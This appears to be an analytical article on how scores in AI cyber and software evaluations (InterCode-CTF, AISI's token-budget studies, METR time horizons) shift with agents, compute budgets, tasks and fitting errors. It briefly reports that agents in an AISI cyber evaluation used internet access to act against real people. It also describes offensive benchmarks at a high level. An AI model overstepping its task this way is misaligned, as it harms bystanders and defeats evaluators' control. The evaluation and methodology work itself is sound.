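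Palisade tested only OpenAI models, so it has no result for Gemini Ultra 1.0. A clean comparison would have run that model on DeepMind's puzzles in Palisade's agent, with a fixed number of attempts, and also repeated DeepMind's own method.

| Model | Earlier method | Palisade's method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 24 of 81 (DeepMind's agent) | No run by Palisade |
| GPT-4o | 26 of 85 (InterCode's agent, 1 attempt) | 79 of 85 (5 attempts) |

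The GPT-4o row is much better evidence than the 95% headline. Palisade ran GPT-4o in InterCode's original agent and later in its own agent, where GPT-4o also wrote the plans. GPT-4o solved 43 puzzles with ten attempts in the original agent and 79 with five attempts in Palisade's, so extra retries cannot explain the difference.

With the original agent, GPT-4o solved fewer puzzles than the older GPT-4 (26 versus 40), so even the ranking of models may depend on the method.

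Palisade then removed or replaced parts of its best agent one at a time. The agent solved 10 fewer puzzles when the smaller GPT-4o-mini chose the commands, and eight fewer when Palisade went back to InterCode's way of reading commands. Each of the other changes reduced the number solved by two to four. No single technique was responsible for most of the gain.

Some of the 79 may reflect memorization. Palisade saw agents submit flags from unrelated puzzles, and in a control experiment, an agent that had to submit flags without solving the puzzles got nine right. Turtayev and colleagues thought seven of these were easy, but suspected that OpenAI's training data had included part of the benchmark. Without those nine, Palisade's best agent would still have solved at least 72 of 76, though memorization could have helped in less visible ways on other puzzles.

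The paper also does not describe a separate development set of the kind METR uses. Palisade improved the agent over several weeks using logs from its experiments, which probably inflated the score.

### What readers could have concluded

The scores in Meta's April paper indicated that GPT-4 Turbo rarely exploited these flaws when it had to answer immediately and without tools. They did not support Meta's broader statement about what models could do in their present state. Project Zero's caution suggests that the practical conclusion may still have been right in mid-2024, even though the buffer-overflow score behind it was 20 times too low. A revised score need not reverse a judgement about risk, but that judgement can no longer be based on the original low score.

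DeepMind's score of 24 out of 81 likewise came from one model in one agent. The agent may have been holding the model back, because Phuong and colleagues had found that the model often had the right action among its options but did not rank it first. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (October 2024) nevertheless summarised DeepMind's evaluation as finding poor performance and minimal risk.

Meta acknowledged Project Zero's work in its next paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, published in July. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) reported that Llama 3 405B had beaten GPT-4 Turbo by 22% on the exploitation tests. They noted that the models had answered without tools or worked examples, and that Naptime had shown how tools and scaffolding could improve the results. Testing without these aids was reasonable for comparing models, but Wan and colleagues also used the results to argue that models had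 no breakthrough ability to exploit software.

The April paper gives only the original scores, so its readers would need to find the July paper to learn of the re-run. Copies of the April paper also give different success rates for prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile text overrides a model's instructions. One abstract gives 26% to 41%, while Meta's web page for *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), also dated 18 April, gives 25% to 50%.

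The most detailed note on DeepMind's result is on the *InterCode* page of Inspect Evals, a public library of evaluation code that AISI hosts. DeepMind's main text mentions 19 excluded puzzles, which fits the total of 81, but its appendix lists 26. The page also records that the library's maintainers could not reproduce the score of 24 out of 81 because Google has retired the Gemini 1.0 models. For the same reason, nobody outside Google can now measure how far DeepMind's method understated Gemini Ultra 1.0's abilities.

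### Where the benchmarks stand now

InterCode-CTF no longer separates the strongest models. In February 2026, Inspect Evals reported scores of 93.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 89.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 78 puzzles. Palisade got slightly higher scores from 2024 models, but it used different software, puzzles and attempt rules, so the difference does not show a decline. A newsletter by Doroshenko lists a run by Lyptus Research in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved every puzzle on the first attempt.

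*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* later included the set among the tasks used to estimate the length of hacking jobs that models can complete. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test models small enough to run on local hardware, and it is still difficult for them.

Evaluators have moved to harder tests for frontier models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes new benchmarks from several companies, including one on gaining entry to restricted networks. *ExploitGym* uses 898 cases from real vulnerabilities, including flaws in the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them. The model is given an input that triggers the flaw, so the benchmark does not test the search for flaws, which Project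 Zero considered important. Even so, Project Zero's 2024 judgement about practical impact is too old to apply to current models.

Inspect Evals now numbers the versions of its InterCode test and keeps a changelog. Its February scores came from version 2.1.0. In April 2026 the maintainers replaced the default agent and warned that a new reminder in its instructions might lead models to submit answers earlier. The changelog therefore shows that the April version uses a different method from the one that produced the February scores.

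## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber results at different compute budgets

The teams that re-ran cyber benchmarks in 2024 changed tools and retries at the same time, and sometimes tasks and models too. AISI has since varied only the token budget on its own cyber tests. Allowing twenty times as many tokens multiplied its time-horizon estimates by six or seven and made progress from one model to the next look faster.

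### The narrow cyber suite

AISI's "narrow" suite consists of capture-the-flag tasks that each test one skill, such as breaking a cipher, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that the full suite has 96 tasks across four difficulty levels. Someone with a technical background but little security experience can usually solve the easiest tasks, while the hardest typically require at least ten years' experience.

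AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how the institute estimates time horizons from these tasks. To set task lengths, AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculates horizons at an 80% success rate, which gives shorter horizons than the 50% rate METR uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

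The suite has few long tasks. In May, only six took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. AISI had few human timings for any of the six.

AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do. It says it keeps the cap partly because a constant budget makes results comparable over time. Without the cap, recent models' success rates also never fell to 80%, so AISI could not calculate a horizon for them.

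### Two doubling times, and two models above the trend

To measure the pace of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date and reports how long the horizon takes to double. It estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would multiply by about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by about 5.9 at the second.

New models explain only part of that change. The 8-month estimate comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes horizons rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The February estimate included later models, but it also started in late 2024, when reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Leaving out the slower early years would shorten the estimated doubling time even if no new model had come out.

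The earlier estimate also relied on experts' guesses of task lengths, and AISI called it an upper bound, so it already allowed for faster progress. AISI could have separated these causes by starting the curve in late 2024 but using only the models available in November. The May post gives no such figure, so the drop from 8 to 4.7 months is not enough to tell how much progress sped up between November and February.

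AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn and refitting the curve. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This test is useful because the curve is fitted to few models, but it cannot detect an error that affects every model, such as a cap that is too low or a set of unrepresentative long tasks.

Estimates from other groups' data are similar. From METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But Lyptus reported results at a budget of 2 million tokens, so its figure may understate progress for the same reason as AISI's cyber estimate.

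Two models that appeared in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did far better than the trend predicted. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

The new models caused this change, because AISI had kept the 2.5-million-token cap. No older model's horizon changed. AISI could not tell how far above the trend the two new models were, because the suite had no tasks long enough to make them fail regularly. AISI also thought it was too early to tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

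### One set of runs, many budgets

In a study published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far more tokens than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long run with a summary so the model can keep working within its limited memory. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

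AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added four points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, would add about 17 points. Another 17 points would take a budget of 1 billion tokens. Larger budgets therefore keep raising the success rate, but in this example each further 17 points requires 20 times the budget.

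In July AISI proposed that evaluators treat capability as a curve over compute instead of a single score. McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper was the first of two technical papers that AISI announced with that proposal, show how to draw the curve. For each successful run, the evaluator records how many tokens the model had used when it found the solution. The score at a budget of t tokens is then:

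S(t) = runs solved within t tokens ÷ all runs.

In an invented example, a model attempts one task in five separate runs. Three runs succeed, after 1 million, 4 million and 20 million tokens, and two never do. The success rate is 20% at a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million.

A single set of long runs therefore gives a result for every smaller budget. It also works like a bridging run, since only the stopping point changes while the model, tasks and scaffold stay the same. If the model is told its budget, however, a 50-million-token run cut off at 2.5 million tokens may not match a run limited to 2.5 million from the start, because the model may use tokens differently when it has more of them.

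AISI estimated time horizons this way, counting any success after the cut-off as a failure. The table gives the results AISI published in July.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% horizon of one recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| 80% horizon at the current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Trend for models released over the past year | baseline | about 60% steeper |

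Each difference is due entirely to the budget. The 40-minute figure was still a correct estimate of what the model could do with 2.5 million tokens. It misled only readers who took it as the longest job the model could reliably finish.

The last row matters most for forecasts. If "60% steeper" means 60% more doublings in the same period, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. AISI has not published that figure, and its two trends cover different periods, so it only indicates the size of the effect. Even so, a drop of nearly two months is much larger than the change from leaving out any single model, which was at most 0.6 months, so the leave-one-out range understated the estimate's uncertainty.

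The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others. It is longer than the longest task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so it is probably an extrapolation. AISI also said in May that it could not calculate horizons without the cap. The July estimates used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and may be how AISI got a finite number for models that rarely failed.

### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

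AISI found that token use rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need for a task, although individual tasks varied a great deal. The comparison covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, using the successful run with the fewest tokens it could find for each. The pattern held even for these runs, which suggests that longer tasks use more tokens mainly because the work requires them, not because of waste.

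One example is "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network that the model has to attack through a long chain of steps). AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI describes the relationship between tokens and human task time as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. It estimates that a one-minute task takes roughly thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The exponent and these examples are not quite consistent. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even an exponent of 1 would multiply the tokens by only 60, which is too little to get from thousands to millions. The exponent may describe human time as a function of tokens, or the examples may be imprecise. In either case, the cap affects long tasks first.

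An invented example shows how this can hide the difference between two models.

| Time a person needs | Tokens the older model needs | Tokens the newer model needs |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 0.5 million | 0.3 million |
| 1 hour | 2 million | 1 million |
| 4 hours | cannot solve it | 6 million |
| 12 hours | cannot solve it | 20 million |

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, each model solves two tasks, so they look equally capable. Raising the cap to 50 million lets the newer model solve all four, while the older one still solves two. The lower cap doesn't reduce the older model's score because it would have failed the long tasks anyway.

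McFadyen and colleagues split newer models' gains on AISI's cyber tasks into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them. Newer models improved on all three, and the gains in reach and reliability were largest on the harder tasks.

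Token caps have lowered newer models' results more than older models' in the tests so far, but this could change. A model that needs fewer tokens is less affected by a cap. Mythos Preview solved tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens, so a low cap does not always hide a new model's ability on long tasks. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

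Even 50 million tokens was too few to find the models' limits. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast the score was still rising at the cap:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2.

The value g is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, g is about 10. A curve counted as having levelled off if g was below 1. On the cyber tasks, g was still above 1 for all ten models at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are lower bounds.

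The second technical paper, *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), explains why the overall curve is so smooth by looking at tasks one at a time. On any one task, a model's successful runs tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so its chance of success rises steeply around a particular budget. That budget differs from task to task, so the average over many tasks rises gradually. This also means that more attempts are a poor substitute for longer ones. If a task takes a model about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million tokens each will probably all fail.

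### A comparable figure or a complete one

Results under a constant cap form a fixed-method series, in which tasks, tools and budget stay the same from model to model. A best-known-method series instead records the highest valid result so far for each model by any method. A fixed-method series is better for measuring how much models have improved, but the best known result is more relevant to what an attacker could do with a particular model, because attackers can choose their own budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold.

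The fixed method works well for some comparisons. In July, AISI measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind the best closed ones. It used 70 tasks that it keeps for historical comparison, with the 2.5-million-token cap. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The cap lowered the scores, but each open model still matched the same closed model when AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

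Giving every model the same token budget works less well for measuring the speed of progress, because it reveals a smaller share of what the stronger models can do. Results measured at a constant 2.5 million tokens can therefore show a slower trend than the same models would show with more tokens.

Even with a constant token cap, a change in the scaffold can also make results incomparable. After AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold, the new version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens a basic one needed. At that success rate, 2.5 million tokens in the improved scaffold were equivalent to about 19 million in the basic one. If AISI changed the scaffold halfway through the series under the same cap, the scores would jump without any change in the models.

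The values in a best-known-method series also depend on how much effort went into testing each model. A model that engineers have worked on for months will look better than one tested for two days, even if the second is more capable. A trend drawn through such results would not separate improvements in the models from improvements in testing.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide shared range. If an evaluator publishes the whole curve of scores against token budget, readers can find the score at any budget on the curve and the highest score at the largest budget. That highest score is the best for only one scaffold, so the curve does not fully replace a record of the best known results.

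The main objection is cost. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens per run, or up to about 27 billion tokens for one model. In March, AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 each on average, so 535 similar runs would cost about $5,350. That is affordable for a government institute testing a few important models, but the cost rises quickly with longer tasks and larger budgets.

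Methods that use less compute can answer some of the same questions. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, cut off at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of models. Predicting which new tasks a new model could solve was much harder, and those tasks are the most important ones for dangerous capabilities. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can still solve new tasks when it gets more compute.

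Irregular proposed a different way to choose the budget, based on the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but testing only up to that budget can miss dangerous capabilities, because an attacker with money may be willing to pay more per success.

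Readers cannot place a score on a curve of performance against compute unless they know the budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' announcements and public leaderboards, for the five non-cyber benchmarks in their study, and 42 of the sources did not give a token limit.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a cyber range with 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports that the model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

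In May AISI published new results for Mythos Preview. The model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Anthropic had given AISI a newer checkpoint in the meantime.

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint under the same model name, so the May result does not revise the April one. The first checkpoint's result is still three out of ten, and a database should keep both figures under separate labels. If AISI had given the first checkpoint 200 million tokens and seen it succeed five times, that would have been new evidence about the model tested in April. A company deciding whether to release the newer checkpoint would need the May result. Anyone judging a decision made in April should use the result for the checkpoint available then.

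The gap between the two results on "The Last Ones" is also weak evidence of improvement. Equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least as wide as three against six by chance more than a third of the time. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" make a real improvement more plausible. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do.

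The way performance scales with token budget may also have changed. In April AISI found that the model was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected further progress with larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues, using the newer checkpoint, found that its average progress levelled off before the token limit, at a high score but short of full completion. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues had seen no plateau on the range when they tested seven older models, released up to February 2026, in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Raising those models' budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

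### Results since July 2026

AISI explicitly warns that some of its newer results may change. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 is a Chinese model whose weights were due for release at the end of that month. AISI said separately that it would test the model on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public.

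In August, AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had used their internet access to act against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October the institute was ready to resume most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations. These precautions were necessary, but they may affect scores. AISI had given agents internet access because an attacker would have it, and a model without it might do worse. Running an older model under both sets of rules would show how much the change affects scores.

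On 1 December AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Unlike "The Last Ones", it has strong security controls and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

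With a cap of 50 million tokens, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have counted as failures. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for the same model, presumably for its fastest run.

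AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, a better scaffold or human help might improve them. That is reasonable for the range as AISI built it, but the scores may not be a lower bound for the test AISI meant to set. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the range's router settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so a correctly configured range might be harder. If AISI fixes the router and reruns the same models, it will need to label the new results as coming from a changed task.

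## METR's time horizons: a series corrected and re-estimated

AISI could measure the effect of the token budget because it changed nothing else. METR's time horizons, by contrast, changed for several reasons in early 2026. METR altered its tasks and test software in January and corrected a statistical mistake in March. The horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, then fell to about 294. METR published enough detail for readers to separate the effects of some of these changes, but not all.

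### How success rates become a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They tested models on 170 tasks that take people anything from one second to 30 hours. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, and for these they set the pass mark at the level that people reached. They then fitted this curve to each model's results:

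p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and p is the predicted chance that the model succeeds at it. Each model has two fitted values, the 50% time horizon h and a slope β that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and p is 50% when t equals h.

The same formula is easier to use as odds:

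p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1. Its odds of success are 2 to 1 (67%) on a two-hour task and 1 to 2 (33%) on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is one hour. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes, with the same 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

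METR chooses the h and β that make a model's actual results most probable. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the same family, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, it draws random samples of families, then of tasks, then of runs, and repeats the fit on each sample.

The interval therefore allows for chance in which tasks are in the suite. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any particular model. One of the paper's main authors later made the same point in a note for METR. Opus 4.5's first published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author could not tell whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

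Some of the imprecision comes from conventions that the interval doesn't account for. When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, and the ordinary average would be about 25% longer. METR also ignores people who tried and failed, although a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. The note's author defends these choices as reasonable and thinks consistency matters most. In January 2026, METR gave up some consistency for a better set of tasks.

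### Version 1.1: more tasks, new software, fewer models

METR called its new estimates Time Horizon 1.1 and the old ones 1.0. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or human completion time of another 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. If all 53 altered tasks were among the 155 it kept, 102 tasks were unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite. METR also switched from Vivaria, test software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, AISI's open-source framework.

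METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had a version 1.0 horizon. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and some models were so far behind the leading models at release that new estimates would barely have changed the trend. The version 1.1 estimates for o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 still come from the old software, because METR ran these models on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them.

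The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets, for seven of the re-estimated models.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
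| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR found it reassuring that the new estimates generally fell inside the old intervals. In this table, only the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 falls just outside its old interval. But this is a weak test, because the intervals show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the old tasks were still in the suite, so the two versions should agree much more closely than the intervals require.

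The additional long tasks made the newest estimates more precise. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 before, and estimated the rest. The interval does not account for errors in task length, so it narrowed even though METR had no better knowledge of how long these tasks take.

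The effect on the trend attracted more attention than the effect on any one model. These are the times in which the leading models' horizon doubled, in days:

| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row looks unchanged partly because METR had no new estimates for pre-2023 models and used the old ones in both columns. METR describes progress in the second row as 20% faster under version 1.1. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but that means 26% more doublings in the same period, and growth of nearly sevenfold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

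A good part of that difference comes from lower estimates for old models rather than higher ones for new models. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubles 5.7 times in version 1.0 and 6.5 times in version 1.1. GPT-4's lower estimate in version 1.1 accounts for about four-fifths of that increase, or half if the comparison ends with GPT-5 instead. METR also fitted the two trends to different sets of models, 17 leading models for version 1.0 and 11 for version 1.1.

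METR explains that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and it accepted a slight change in the quantity it was estimating to get a better suite. Croushore and Stark would have called this a structural revision, like the switch to chain weighting in the GDP data. The revision is a reason to prefer the newer series, but not evidence that AI progress sped up between the two releases.

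*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong essay, presented the release of version 1.1 alongside a claim that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Version 1.0 already supported that rate, since its doubling time of 109 days implies tenfold growth a year. The 89 days in version 1.1 imply growth of about 17-fold. The evidence of acceleration was the break around 2024, which appears in both versions.

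### Why o3's figure changed

To separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software, METR ran bridging tests. It ran three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, with each combination of tasks and software. For o3 the horizons in minutes were:

| | Old software (Vivaria) | New software (Inspect) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The horizon rose by 25 minutes from the old method to the new one. (METR's headline table gives 121 minutes for version 1.1, and METR does not explain the extra two minutes in its announcement.) Two paths lead from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and they divide the 25 minutes differently.

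| Order of the changes | Effect of software | Effect of tasks | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software first, then tasks | −16 | +41 | +25 |
| Tasks first, then software | +3 | +22 | +25 |

If METR had changed the software first, it would have concluded that the new software lowered o3's horizon by 17%, but if it had changed the tasks first, the software would have seemed to make almost no difference. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because the software had a different effect on each set of tasks, and the part of the change due to that interaction can't be assigned to the software or the tasks alone. Averaging the two orders gives −6.5 minutes for the software and +31.5 for the tasks, but this is only a convention, and the four figures are more informative than any division of the total.

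Chance also affects all four. Each comes from a separate set of runs, and a model that solves a task on five of eight attempts one week may solve it on four or six the next. METR points out that its published intervals overstate this variation between runs. The interval for o3 on the old tasks was 49 to 171 minutes in Vivaria and 39 to 150 in Inspect, but most of that width reflects the choice of tasks, which was the same in both.

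Comparing the scores task by task is a better test. When METR did this on the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR took this as reasonable evidence that these two models had performed slightly better with the old scaffold. But about two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, so a real advantage for Vivaria should have appeared there too, and for o3 it did not. Either the added tasks happened to favour Inspect or part of the 16-minute gap was noise. Running o3 a second time on the old tasks in the old software would have shown how much the figure varies between identical runs.

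METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the revisions, and the new suite supports this, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o also differed by only a minute between the two programs. The old tasks give a less tidy picture:

| Model, old tasks only | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
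| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Three horizons fell and two rose, by 5% to 35%. No common factor converts Vivaria results into Inspect results, so the old figures for the 19 models that METR left out cannot be converted to version 1.1. They remain usable, but only in comparisons with other version 1.0 figures.

### A correction without any new runs

The mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 was in the curve fitting. METR had intended to choose the h and β that made the results most probable. Its code instead maximised

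C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10.

The log-likelihood measures how well a curve fits the results. The second term penalises steep curves. Statisticians use this technique, called regularisation, to stop a fit from following noise too closely, but METR had no good reason to want it here. The penalty made every curve a little flatter than the data justified. METR fixed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

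A flatter curve changes the horizon most for the weakest and strongest models. A strong model solves most of the suite, so the data come mainly from tasks it can do, and METR has to extend the curve to longer tasks to find the 50% point. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. With a β of 1, the curve reaches 50% at four hours. With a β of 0.9, it reaches 50% at about 4 hours 40 minutes, so a 10% flatter slope lengthens the horizon by 17%. For a weak model, which fails most tasks, a flatter curve shortens the horizon instead. The mistake had therefore widened the gap between weak and strong models and slightly exaggerated the pace of progress.

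The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model in the series, was added on 20 February with a horizon of about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The correction 11 days later reduced that estimate by 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes.

For Opus 4.5, the correction roughly cancelled the January revision. Metavert, which took its figures from METR's data file in October, gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4, compared with METR's first estimate of 4.8 hours. Between the two estimates, METR replaced much of the task suite, all of the test software and part of the statistical method, which a reader could not tell from the two values alone. The lasting change was in the interval, whose upper limit fell by half.

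A 17% error is small compared with intervals this wide, and at a doubling time of 131 days it corresponds to only about five weeks of progress. It still matters to anyone who combines figures, because METR's January announcement, which gave a doubling time of 89 days, predates the correction. Quoting that doubling time with the corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 mixes estimates from before and after the correction, even though METR labels both as version 1.1.

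### How much other reasonable choices matter

After finding one mistake, METR checked what else in the method might be affecting the results. It published these checks later in March, mostly on Opus 4.6, because estimates for a model near the limit of the task suite depend most on modelling choices. The table shows how the model's 50% horizon changes with those choices.

| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
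|---|---:|
| Published estimate after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row shows an odd effect of the logistic curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and when METR replaced those failures with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell by three hours even though its record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours whose results could constrain the curve at the long end. The 80% horizon rose, as one would expect, almost doubling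 to over two hours.

Giving every model the same slope avoids some of this instability. METR compared about ten kinds of curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it, and the shared-slope curve predicted them best. With that curve, METR reports a horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes for Opus 4.6, after an adjustment that lowered it by 6%. The unadjusted value is about 8 hours 20 minutes, nearly a third below the published estimate.

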